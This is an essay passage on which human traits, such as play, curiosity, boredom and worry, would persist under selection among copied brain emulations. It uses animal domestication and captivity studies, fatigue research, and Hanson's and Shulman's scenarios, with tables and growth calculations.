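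The difference is at least partly inherited. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a study in which Harri and colleagues compared foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations with ordinary farm foxes and hybrids of the two. Depending on the measure, they tested 12 to 19 tame foxes, 9 or 10 farm foxes and 8 to 13 hybrids. The tame foxes were more willing to eat with a person present, and they had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood both before and after being caught and restrained. The hybrids were in between, as one would expect if genes were responsible.

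The foxes in the middle row are as relevant to emulations as the tame ones. Farmers fed them and kept predators away, but nobody chose the tamest as parents, and they remained much more wary than the tame line. A protected life evidently doesn't remove fear quickly. Fear disappeared much faster when people bred the animals that looked least frightened.

Belyaev's fox experiment supports Caplan's expectation that employers could shape the workforce by choosing whom to copy, but it doesn't show which traits they would want. Belyaev's breeders selected against fear whether or not it was useful to a fox, whereas an employer would mostly select for output. The foxes bred for aggression show that the same method can also make a trait stronger. If anxious lawyers made fewer mistakes, employers who copied the best lawyers would end up with anxious ones.

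Selecting for one trait may also change others. The tame foxes developed floppy ears, shorter snouts and a longer breeding season, and many domestic animals have similar features. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* disputes the usual view that selection for tameness causes these changes. Some of the traits may also have been present in the farm foxes before Belyaev started. The foxes are therefore weak evidence about which other traits might change if employers copied only calm people.

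### Why captive animals play and explore more

Captive animals often show more play and curiosity than wild ones, the opposite of what one might expect if safety made these traits useless. Webber and Lee predicted that elephant calves in zoos would play less than wild ones, mainly because they meet fewer different partners. They compared 15 calves at three British zoos with 231 wild calves in Kenya and Sri Lanka. The captive calves spent an average of up to 22% of the day playing, compared with about 15% for wild Asian calves and 5% for wild African ones.

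The captive sample was small and individual calves varied a great deal, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference. The zoo calves probably hadn't evolved to be more playful, because elephants breed slowly and have spent few generations in zoos. Webber and Lee think the calves had more spare time, because keepers gave them food that was easy to eat and they had no predators to watch for or moving herd to keep up with. By the age of two, wild calves spend more than half the day feeding themselves. Webber and Lee also cite experiments in which extra food increased play in wild deer and meerkats within the animals' own lifetimes.

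An animal can therefore play much more without any change in its inherited tendency to play. Suppose a calf plays for a third of the time it has left after feeding, travelling and watching for danger, and that it has three free hours a day in the wild and nine in a zoo. It would play for one hour in the wild and three in the zoo. An emulation with the same tendency to play but no free time would not play at all.

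More play doesn't always mean that an animal's life is good. Webber and Lee suggest that the zoo calves may have played partly because they had little else to do. Riding-school horses sometimes play under severe stress. Some species play less in captivity because they lack partners or opportunities.

Captivity has a similar effect on curiosity. In 2015 Sofia Forss and colleagues put unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed how wild orangutans responded. They mostly kept away from the objects for months, while zoo orangutans soon approached and handled the same kinds of object. A wild orangutan can learn from its mother what is safe to eat and touch, so it may gain little from testing strange things, and a mistake could poison it. In a zoo, new objects come from keepers and are usually harmless.

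This change, too, can happen within a lifetime. In 2017 Laura Damerius and colleagues tested 103 orangutans in zoos and rescue centres, and those more interested in people explored more and solved more problems. Many orangutans in rescue centres were born in the forest and came into human care when young, so evolution in captivity can't explain their curiosity. The study doesn't prove that contact with people caused it, because curious orangutans may take more interest in people to begin with.

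Domestic animals are harder to interpret. Mallpress and Špinka say that play seems more common in domestic and captive animals than in wild ones, but domestic animals differ from their wild relatives in both genes and upbringing. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* makes this point about dogs and wolves, and gives it as the reason for studying foxes that live under controlled conditions.

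Captive animals can go on playing and exploring because nobody selects against it. An elephant calf in a zoo gets as much food if it plays for three hours as if it plays for one, and keepers don't favor the least playful elephants for breeding. An emulation economy might offer the same safety, but without the free food or the indifference to how workers spend their time. Zoo animals are therefore good evidence that safety doesn't destroy playfulness, but we can't infer much from them about whether it would survive competition.

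The difference between learned and inherited change would also matter less for emulations. If a zoo elephant's calf grew up in the wild, it would probably play about as much as other wild calves. But if years of routine work had made a template dull and incurious, every later copy of it would start out that way. An employer could restore the curiosity only by going back to an older copy or giving the new ones a different life.

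### Which traits would persist at work

How quickly a useless trait disappears should depend mainly on the average daily loss it causes, and so on how often it occurs. The emulated lawyer in the earlier example loses $1 of her $10 a day by playing for a tenth of her working day. If she works ten hours a day and a useless fear interrupts her for ten minutes once every 100 days, she loses about 17 cents each time. That averages less than a fifth of a cent a day, and the play costs her 600 times as much.

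An employer would also notice the play much more easily than the rare fear. Suppose a copy's daily output varies by about 10% for unrelated reasons. By a standard formula for planning experiments, the employer would need about 16 days of work from playful copies and 16 from unplayful ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference in output. To detect the output lost to the rare fear, it would need more than five million days from each group.

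Responses that are rare and use few resources should therefore be under relaxed selection once they stop being useful, while anything that takes time every day should be under reversed selection. The table applies this to traits an emulation would inherit, on the assumption that each has stopped improving the work.

| Trait | What it would cost a worker | Likely selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of snakes or heights, disgust at rotten food | Almost nothing if she never meets the trigger | Relaxed |
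| Pain | Almost nothing if her virtual body can't be hurt | Relaxed |
| Anger, guilt and grief | Little if they are rare, a lot if they last for days | Relaxed or reversed |
| Worry about mistakes | Some time on most days | Reversed |
| Low mood | Slower work for as long as it lasts | Reversed |
| Jokes and teasing | Seconds, often while working | Relaxed, or weakly reversed |
| Games, sports and hobbies | Hours | Reversed |
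| Reading and experimenting out of curiosity | Minutes or hours on most days | Reversed |

The assumption matters most for worry and curiosity. Because both take time every day, competition would select strongly for or against them. Employers would favour worriers if worrying about deadlines prevented enough mistakes, and calmer people otherwise. A fear of snakes would come up too rarely for employers to care either way.

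The animal cases only partly support this division. The insects that stopped mating fit it well, and the squirrels also fit. But the silent crickets kept making the movements of singing for at least 50 generations, though these take a lot of energy, and the quolls lost a response that should have taken little effort to keep. Relaxed selection also allows a trait to last but doesn't guarantee that it will. An employer could accidentally remove a trait that uses few resources by choosing a template who happened to lack it.

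Curiosity may consist of two traits, a response to novelty and a tendency to boredom, and selection could affect them differently. In a job where nothing new ever happens, nothing would trigger the response to novelty. It would be about as small a burden as the squirrels' response to snakes, so it could lie dormant for a long time. Boredom, however, is triggered by monotony. A lawyer who processed the same form all day might be bored for hours and work more slowly, so such a job would select strongly against boredom.

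## Whether emulation work would be stable and narrow

Jobs as repetitive as processing the same legal form all day might be typical in an emulation economy, or they might be unusual. If they were typical, a taste for novelty would mostly get in the way. Nobody can observe emulation work, so the fullest description of it is Hanson's imagined scenario in *The Age of Em*. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes his estimate that the chance of events matching this scenario exactly is much less than one in a thousand, and his admission that when several options seem about equally likely, he tends to choose one that is easy to analyse. His figures for working hours and job lengths are therefore examples more than forecasts.

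### Workers who start every task rested

Hanson expects emulations that run for years to work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. But short-lived copies would do most of the work, and many of their tasks would take about an hour.

The hour comes from an estimate of human fatigue. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson writes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute. If both rates stay constant, a person who works for ten hours without a break finishes at 40% of her best performance and averages 70%. If she rests for six minutes after every hour of work, she averages 97% while working, but she works for only 60 minutes in every 66. The breaks therefore raise her total output from 70% to 88% of what it would be if she never tired.

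Unlike an animal, an emulation can be saved and copied. An employer can also save a rested worker, run a copy for an hour, end it, and start the next hour with a new copy of the same saved worker. Output stays at 97% without breaks. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this procedure in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He proposes saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it worked best, and using that state for every short task. People usually work below their best because of fatigue, distraction and boredom, and they can't work at all while asleep. Shulman thinks restarts might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than an hour.

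Most of the gain from short-lived copies would come from eliminating sleep and free evenings. A long-lived emulation that works 12 hours in every 24, with breaks, produces as much as she would in 10.6 hours at her best. Copies that each run for an hour, one after another around the clock, produce 23.3 hours' worth. That is 2.2 times as much, in line with Hanson's estimate that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. Each copy could spend half its hour reading notes from earlier copies, and the same work would still cost slightly less than with the long-lived emulation.

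So workers in jobs like these would no longer need leisure to recover. Someone would still have to rest once to create the saved state, but all her copies would share that rest, as they share the holiday in Alexander's example. He also mentions speeding up a worker a thousandfold during her holiday, so that she returns from a week away after about ten minutes. This would save time but not money. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a week of experience would cost about the same at any speed.

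A restarted worker also forgets whatever she learned during the hour. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state once a worker has absorbed the necessary information, then using copies of that state for the separate parts of the job. One worker could read a contract, for example, and twenty copies of her could then each check a few clauses. This would work less well in a negotiation, where each hour depends on impressions from the hour before.

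### What monotony does to people

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. Performance didn't decline if they rested in alternate half hours or had taken the stimulant Benzedrine.

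Psychologists call this kind of sustained watching vigilance, and have since studied how the brain changes during it. Medical Xpress (2024) mentions a 2021 study in which blood flow through the brain fell during vigilance. Magnuson's *Neural and motor responses to mental and physical fatigue* found that either a long, demanding task or sleep loss slowed brain activity and made people less accurate at a complex reaching task. *Thinking too hard can make you tired, scientists say* (Millson, 2022) reports that researchers who analysed the brain's chemistry concluded that too much hard thinking makes decisions more difficult. Texas A&M University (2022) notes that researchers still dispute the origin of mental fatigue after more than a century of research.

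Employers of emulations wouldn't need to settle the dispute. If fatigue comes from the brain's current state, whether its chemistry, slowed activity or a lack of sleep, restarting from an earlier state would remove it. A restart would also remove boredom built up during a task. But it wouldn't make a copy better than the template was when her employer saved her. In Mackworth's test, a copy run for only half an hour would still miss about 16% of the jumps, and a template saved while she was sick of the job would pass that feeling on to every copy.

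Part of what seems like exhaustion may be loss of interest. A PsyPost headline about three experiments on setting goals suggests that challenging goals can prevent mental fatigue. In one of the experiments, which Medical Xpress describes, 108 University of Oregon students spent 26 minutes indicating in which of four boxes on a screen an X appeared, and occasionally reported whether they were focused, distracted or letting their minds wander. If challenging goals can prevent fatigue, an employer might keep a long-lived worker alert by giving her harder targets, without allowing her more time for play.

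Evidence that short breaks improve performance is weaker than Hanson's figures suggest. In 2022 Patricia Albulescu and colleagues combined studies of breaks of up to ten minutes, covering 22 samples and more than 2,300 people. The breaks left people slightly more energetic and less tired, each by about a third of a standard deviation. The average effect on performance was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Longer breaks improved performance more, and recovery from very draining work may take more than ten minutes.

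Shulman cites another study, in which Robert Henning and colleagues gave computer workers frequent short breaks at two sites. Productivity rose only at the smaller site, and only when the breaks included stretching, which an emulation without a body could not do.

The effects of sleep loss are clearer. In a study by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, which Shulman also cites, people who slept six hours a night performed about as badly after two weeks as people who had missed a whole night's sleep. They felt only slightly sleepy, so an employer choosing which state to save would do better to test a template's performance than to ask whether she felt rested.

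None of these studies shows that play helps people recover better than quiet rest does. If it does, a long-lived emulation might still need play to recover, but a copy that can restart fully rested would not.

### One trainee and many workers

The second mechanism that animals lack is copying a trained mind. Suppose a human lawyer trains for 20,000 hours and then works for 80,000, which is one hour of training for every four of work. If an employer trains one emulation for 20,000 hours and makes a million copies that each work for an hour, there is one hour of training for every 50 of work. With ten million copies, there is one for every 500. An employer could therefore afford a much longer education than any human gets, with plenty of time for play.

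Shulman expects employers to experiment with training. They could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, base the next template on those that did best, and delete the rest. If 1,000 trainees differ in productivity with a standard deviation of 5%, the best will be about 16% above average. If half of the variance is due to luck on the day of the test, the next template will be only about 8% better. But copies of a trainee would inherit everything it had learned, unlike the offspring of foxes bred for tameness.

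This kind of selection could favour play even if play made most trainees worse, because an employer that keeps only the best of 1,000 doesn't care about the average one. Suppose playful training lowers average productivity by 5% but doubles the standard deviation, from 5% to 10% of the old average, because playful trainees try more unusual things. Ignoring luck, the best playful trainee would then be about 27% above the old average, compared with 16% for the best of the others. This fits Hanson's expectation that employers will want a lot of variation among trainees. But nobody has measured whether play makes learners more varied, and an employer might get the same variation by changing the lessons at random.

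Employers could select for loyalty as well as skill. Shulman suggests testing copies in staged situations and ending them before new experiences change their values. Employers would then have a reason to keep lives short even if workers never got tired. He expects the market to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to end for the sake of the group. A modest productivity advantage could let such a group outbid other emulations for hardware.

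Hanson disagrees in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argues that a firm relying on short-lived copies of a single emulation would innovate much less. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. The copy that does best on average might be worse at each task than the best specialist. He also suspects that making minds more loyal would make them worse in other ways, perhaps less mentally agile. But he accepts that for some range of tasks, all the workers would be copies of one intensively trained emulation. So his reply supports a variety of templates more than varied work for each copy.

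Small adjustments to minds, which Hanson calls tweaks, could narrow the work further. Shulman expects most experiments with such changes to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but he says a firm could delete the failures and apply the rare successful change to every copy. Staying alert during dull work would be an obvious target, since Benzedrine already makes this possible for a while. Shulman warns that firms might adopt a change even if it increased the risk of insanity, because a firm that fell behind might not be able to pay for its hardware.

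Hanson also expects emulated workers' minds to become less flexible with experience, until they can no longer compete with younger ones. He told Klein that a useful career might last about a subjective century, though his website gives a few centuries.

If play kept minds flexible for longer, employers might have a reason to allow it, but the gain would probably be small. Someone who worked 12 hours a day for a century would work about 438,000 hours. If they needed 20,000 hours of training, a career 10% longer would cut the training per 100 hours of work from 4.6 hours to 4.2. Saving less than half an hour wouldn't make up for much time spent playing. Short-lived copies wouldn't age at all, because an employer could keep making new ones from the same saved lawyer until her knowledge was out of date.

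### How varied the jobs would be

Emulations might do varied work because ordinary machines would take the most repetitive jobs first. Few employers would simulate a whole brain to fill in a form if a small program could do it. A writer in Splice Today suggests that simple robots could do assembly-line work and leave emulations tasks such as managing a bar or writing novels. Hanson similarly said on The Jim Rutt Show that he expected other kinds of automation to do the tasks they were best at and emulations to do the rest.

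But recent AI systems do non-routine work too. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If software takes on tasks like these, the work left for emulations may not be the most interesting part. Some of it might be checking the software's output for occasional errors, much as Mackworth's participants watched for an occasional jump.

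Such systems also make one of Hanson's assumptions less plausible. His scenario requires AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. Jim Rutt, the programme's host, argued that if software reached that level first, there would be little point in emulating brains. Hanson answered that his scenario needs emulations to be the best option only for a substantial fraction of tasks. That may be true, but it leaves open whether those tasks would be varied.

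Fast growth should also add variety to work by making skills obsolete, but a typical emulation would experience that growth as slower than today's. Today's economy doubles about every 15 years, and the one Hanson describes would double every month. At 1,000 times human speed, a typical emulation would experience that month as about 83 years. If skills went out of date in step with growth, she would have to relearn her job less than a fifth as often, in subjective time, as a person does now. Only emulations running at less than about 180 times human speed would experience faster change than people do today.

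The assumption that skills become obsolete in step with economic growth could be wrong in either direction. Hanson expects growth to depend more on adding workers and machines, and less on innovation, than it does now, so skills might last longer. But a new statute can immediately make a lawyer's knowledge obsolete, no matter how fast her mind runs.

Even then, most workers might not have to adapt. The employer could retrain one template and replace the others with copies of her. At 1,000 times human speed, 20,000 hours of retraining would take 20 hours of ordinary time. Rapid change would therefore create work for trainees, but a copy that runs for only an hour might never notice the change.

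The economy could also be much more varied than any one worker's life. A law firm could take on thousands of unusual cases and have each copy check a single clause, whereas a fox has to find its own food, avoid dogs and raise its cubs. Hanson expects emulation firms to have more specific job roles than firms today and to care more about costs relative to novelty. He adds that smarter emulations would specialise more in stable jobs but less in jobs where the work kept changing.

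### How much play would have to add

Suppose an emulation plays for a fraction *p* of her working time. To produce as much as a colleague who never plays, she must be 1/(1 − *p*) times as productive in the remaining time. If she plays for 20% of the time, she must produce 25% more in each remaining hour.

If play adds nothing, the colleague produces 25% more than she does. Now assume that workers earn in proportion to their output, that all their earnings go to buying the next round of copies, and that a copy costs the same whoever it is. Assume also that copies keep the habits of the worker they came from and that nobody protects the less productive. Workers who never play will then leave 25% more copies per round. If they start as 1% of the population, the ratio of non-players to players after *n* rounds is

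(1/99) × 1.25^*n*.

Non-players make up 99% of the population when this ratio reaches 99, which takes

*n* = ln(99²) / ln(1.25) ≈ 41 rounds.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of play.

| Share of working time spent on play | Extra output needed per working hour to break even | Rounds for non-players to go from 1% to 99% if play adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 455 |
| 10% | 11% | 87 |
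| 20% | 25% | 41 |
| 50% | 100% | 13 |

A non-player with only a 5% advantage needs about 188 rounds. The non-player could have that advantage because the other worker wasted 29 minutes of a ten-hour day, or because she played for a fifth of her time and became 19% more productive in the rest. In the second case, play would have helped her a great deal, but she would still lose to someone who never played.

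The length of a round matters as much as the number of rounds. If a round lasts a month, 41 rounds take almost three and a half years, longer than the year or two that Hanson expects the emulation era to last. If a round lasts one subjective day, 188 rounds take about six months of the workers' own time, which at 1,000 times human speed is about four and a half hours of clock time. Rounds this short wouldn't require new hardware, because more productive workers could take over machines that others could no longer afford to rent.

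A single owner could act even faster. If it found that copies of an unplayful template produced 5% more, it could replace its whole workforce with them the next day. Selection would be slower if owners kept the profits instead of buying copies, or if the advantage were too small to notice.

The calculation also assumes that the value of play doesn't depend on how many others play. If joking builds trust, a worker whose colleagues never joke might gain nothing by joking, but a team in which everyone jokes could outperform one in which nobody does. If employers copied whole teams, selection might act on team output and preserve habits that wouldn't help a worker alone.

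### Three jobs compared

The balance would vary between, for example, a checker who compares clauses for an hour and then ends, a project leader who runs for many years, and a template who is still in training and will later have a million copies. Hanson imagines that some fast emulations might spend their subjective lifetimes building one software system, a job like the leader's. The table's entries are inferences from the animal and human evidence, because nobody has studied such workers.

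| Possible function | Short-lived checker | Long-lived project leader | Template in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play as practice | None, since she starts fully trained | Little unless the job changes | Useful if it teaches better than drills |
| Play as preparation for surprises | Little, since she can pass a strange case on | Probably useful | Probably useful, since every copy benefits |
| Play as recovery | None, since a restart replaces it | Useful if it works better than rest | Useful if it works better than rest |
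| Play as bonding | None if she works alone | Useful, especially jokes and teasing | Useful if the employer will copy her team |
| Curiosity about better methods | Little, since what she learns is usually lost | Useful | Useful |
| Boredom | Harmful | Useful when a plan has stopped working | Useful when a lesson has nothing more to teach |
| Worry about mistakes | Useful | Useful | Some use, since clients will suffer from bad habits |
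| Mood | Little use if nothing changes within the hour | Useful for tracking how the project is going | Some use for tracking progress |
| Guilt and loyalty | Useful if nobody monitors her | Useful | Useful, since every copy inherits them |

The checker has little use for play or curiosity, but she still needs something to make her care about errors. Errors may be so rare that she goes the whole hour without finding one, and people tend to stop paying attention when that happens. Airport security systems deal with this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. An employer could plant errors in the same way. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests that they can't distinguish from reality, so a checker who found a strange clause might suspect a test and take extra care. Her worry would then be useful even if the clause had no consequences for anyone.

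The project leader's job is closest to the conditions in which human emotions evolved. It could become more varied than a human manager's, because she could give the dull parts to copies of herself and make the decisions herself. She can't easily restart, because she would forget what she knew about the project and her colleagues. Hanson expects teams in mass labour markets to start and end together and to socialise mostly among themselves, so a leader in such a team would have to get on with the same few people for her whole career.

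The template's situation depends on her age when her brain was scanned. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and the scans to destroy their brains. Later scans would be of young people, who are better at learning. If young people are also more playful, these scans would add playfulness to the economy without any employer seeking it.

An employer might not train a separate template for each job. Hanson thinks training would have an efficient scale, with one intensively trained emulation supplying the workers for a range of tasks. A checker might then be a copy of a curious lawyer and have little use for most of that curiosity during her only hour. If a specialised template took 20,000 more hours to train and made each checker 1% more productive, the gain would make up for the extra training after two million hours of checking. A large industry might reach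 that total in a day, but in a small one it could be cheaper to keep using the curious lawyer.
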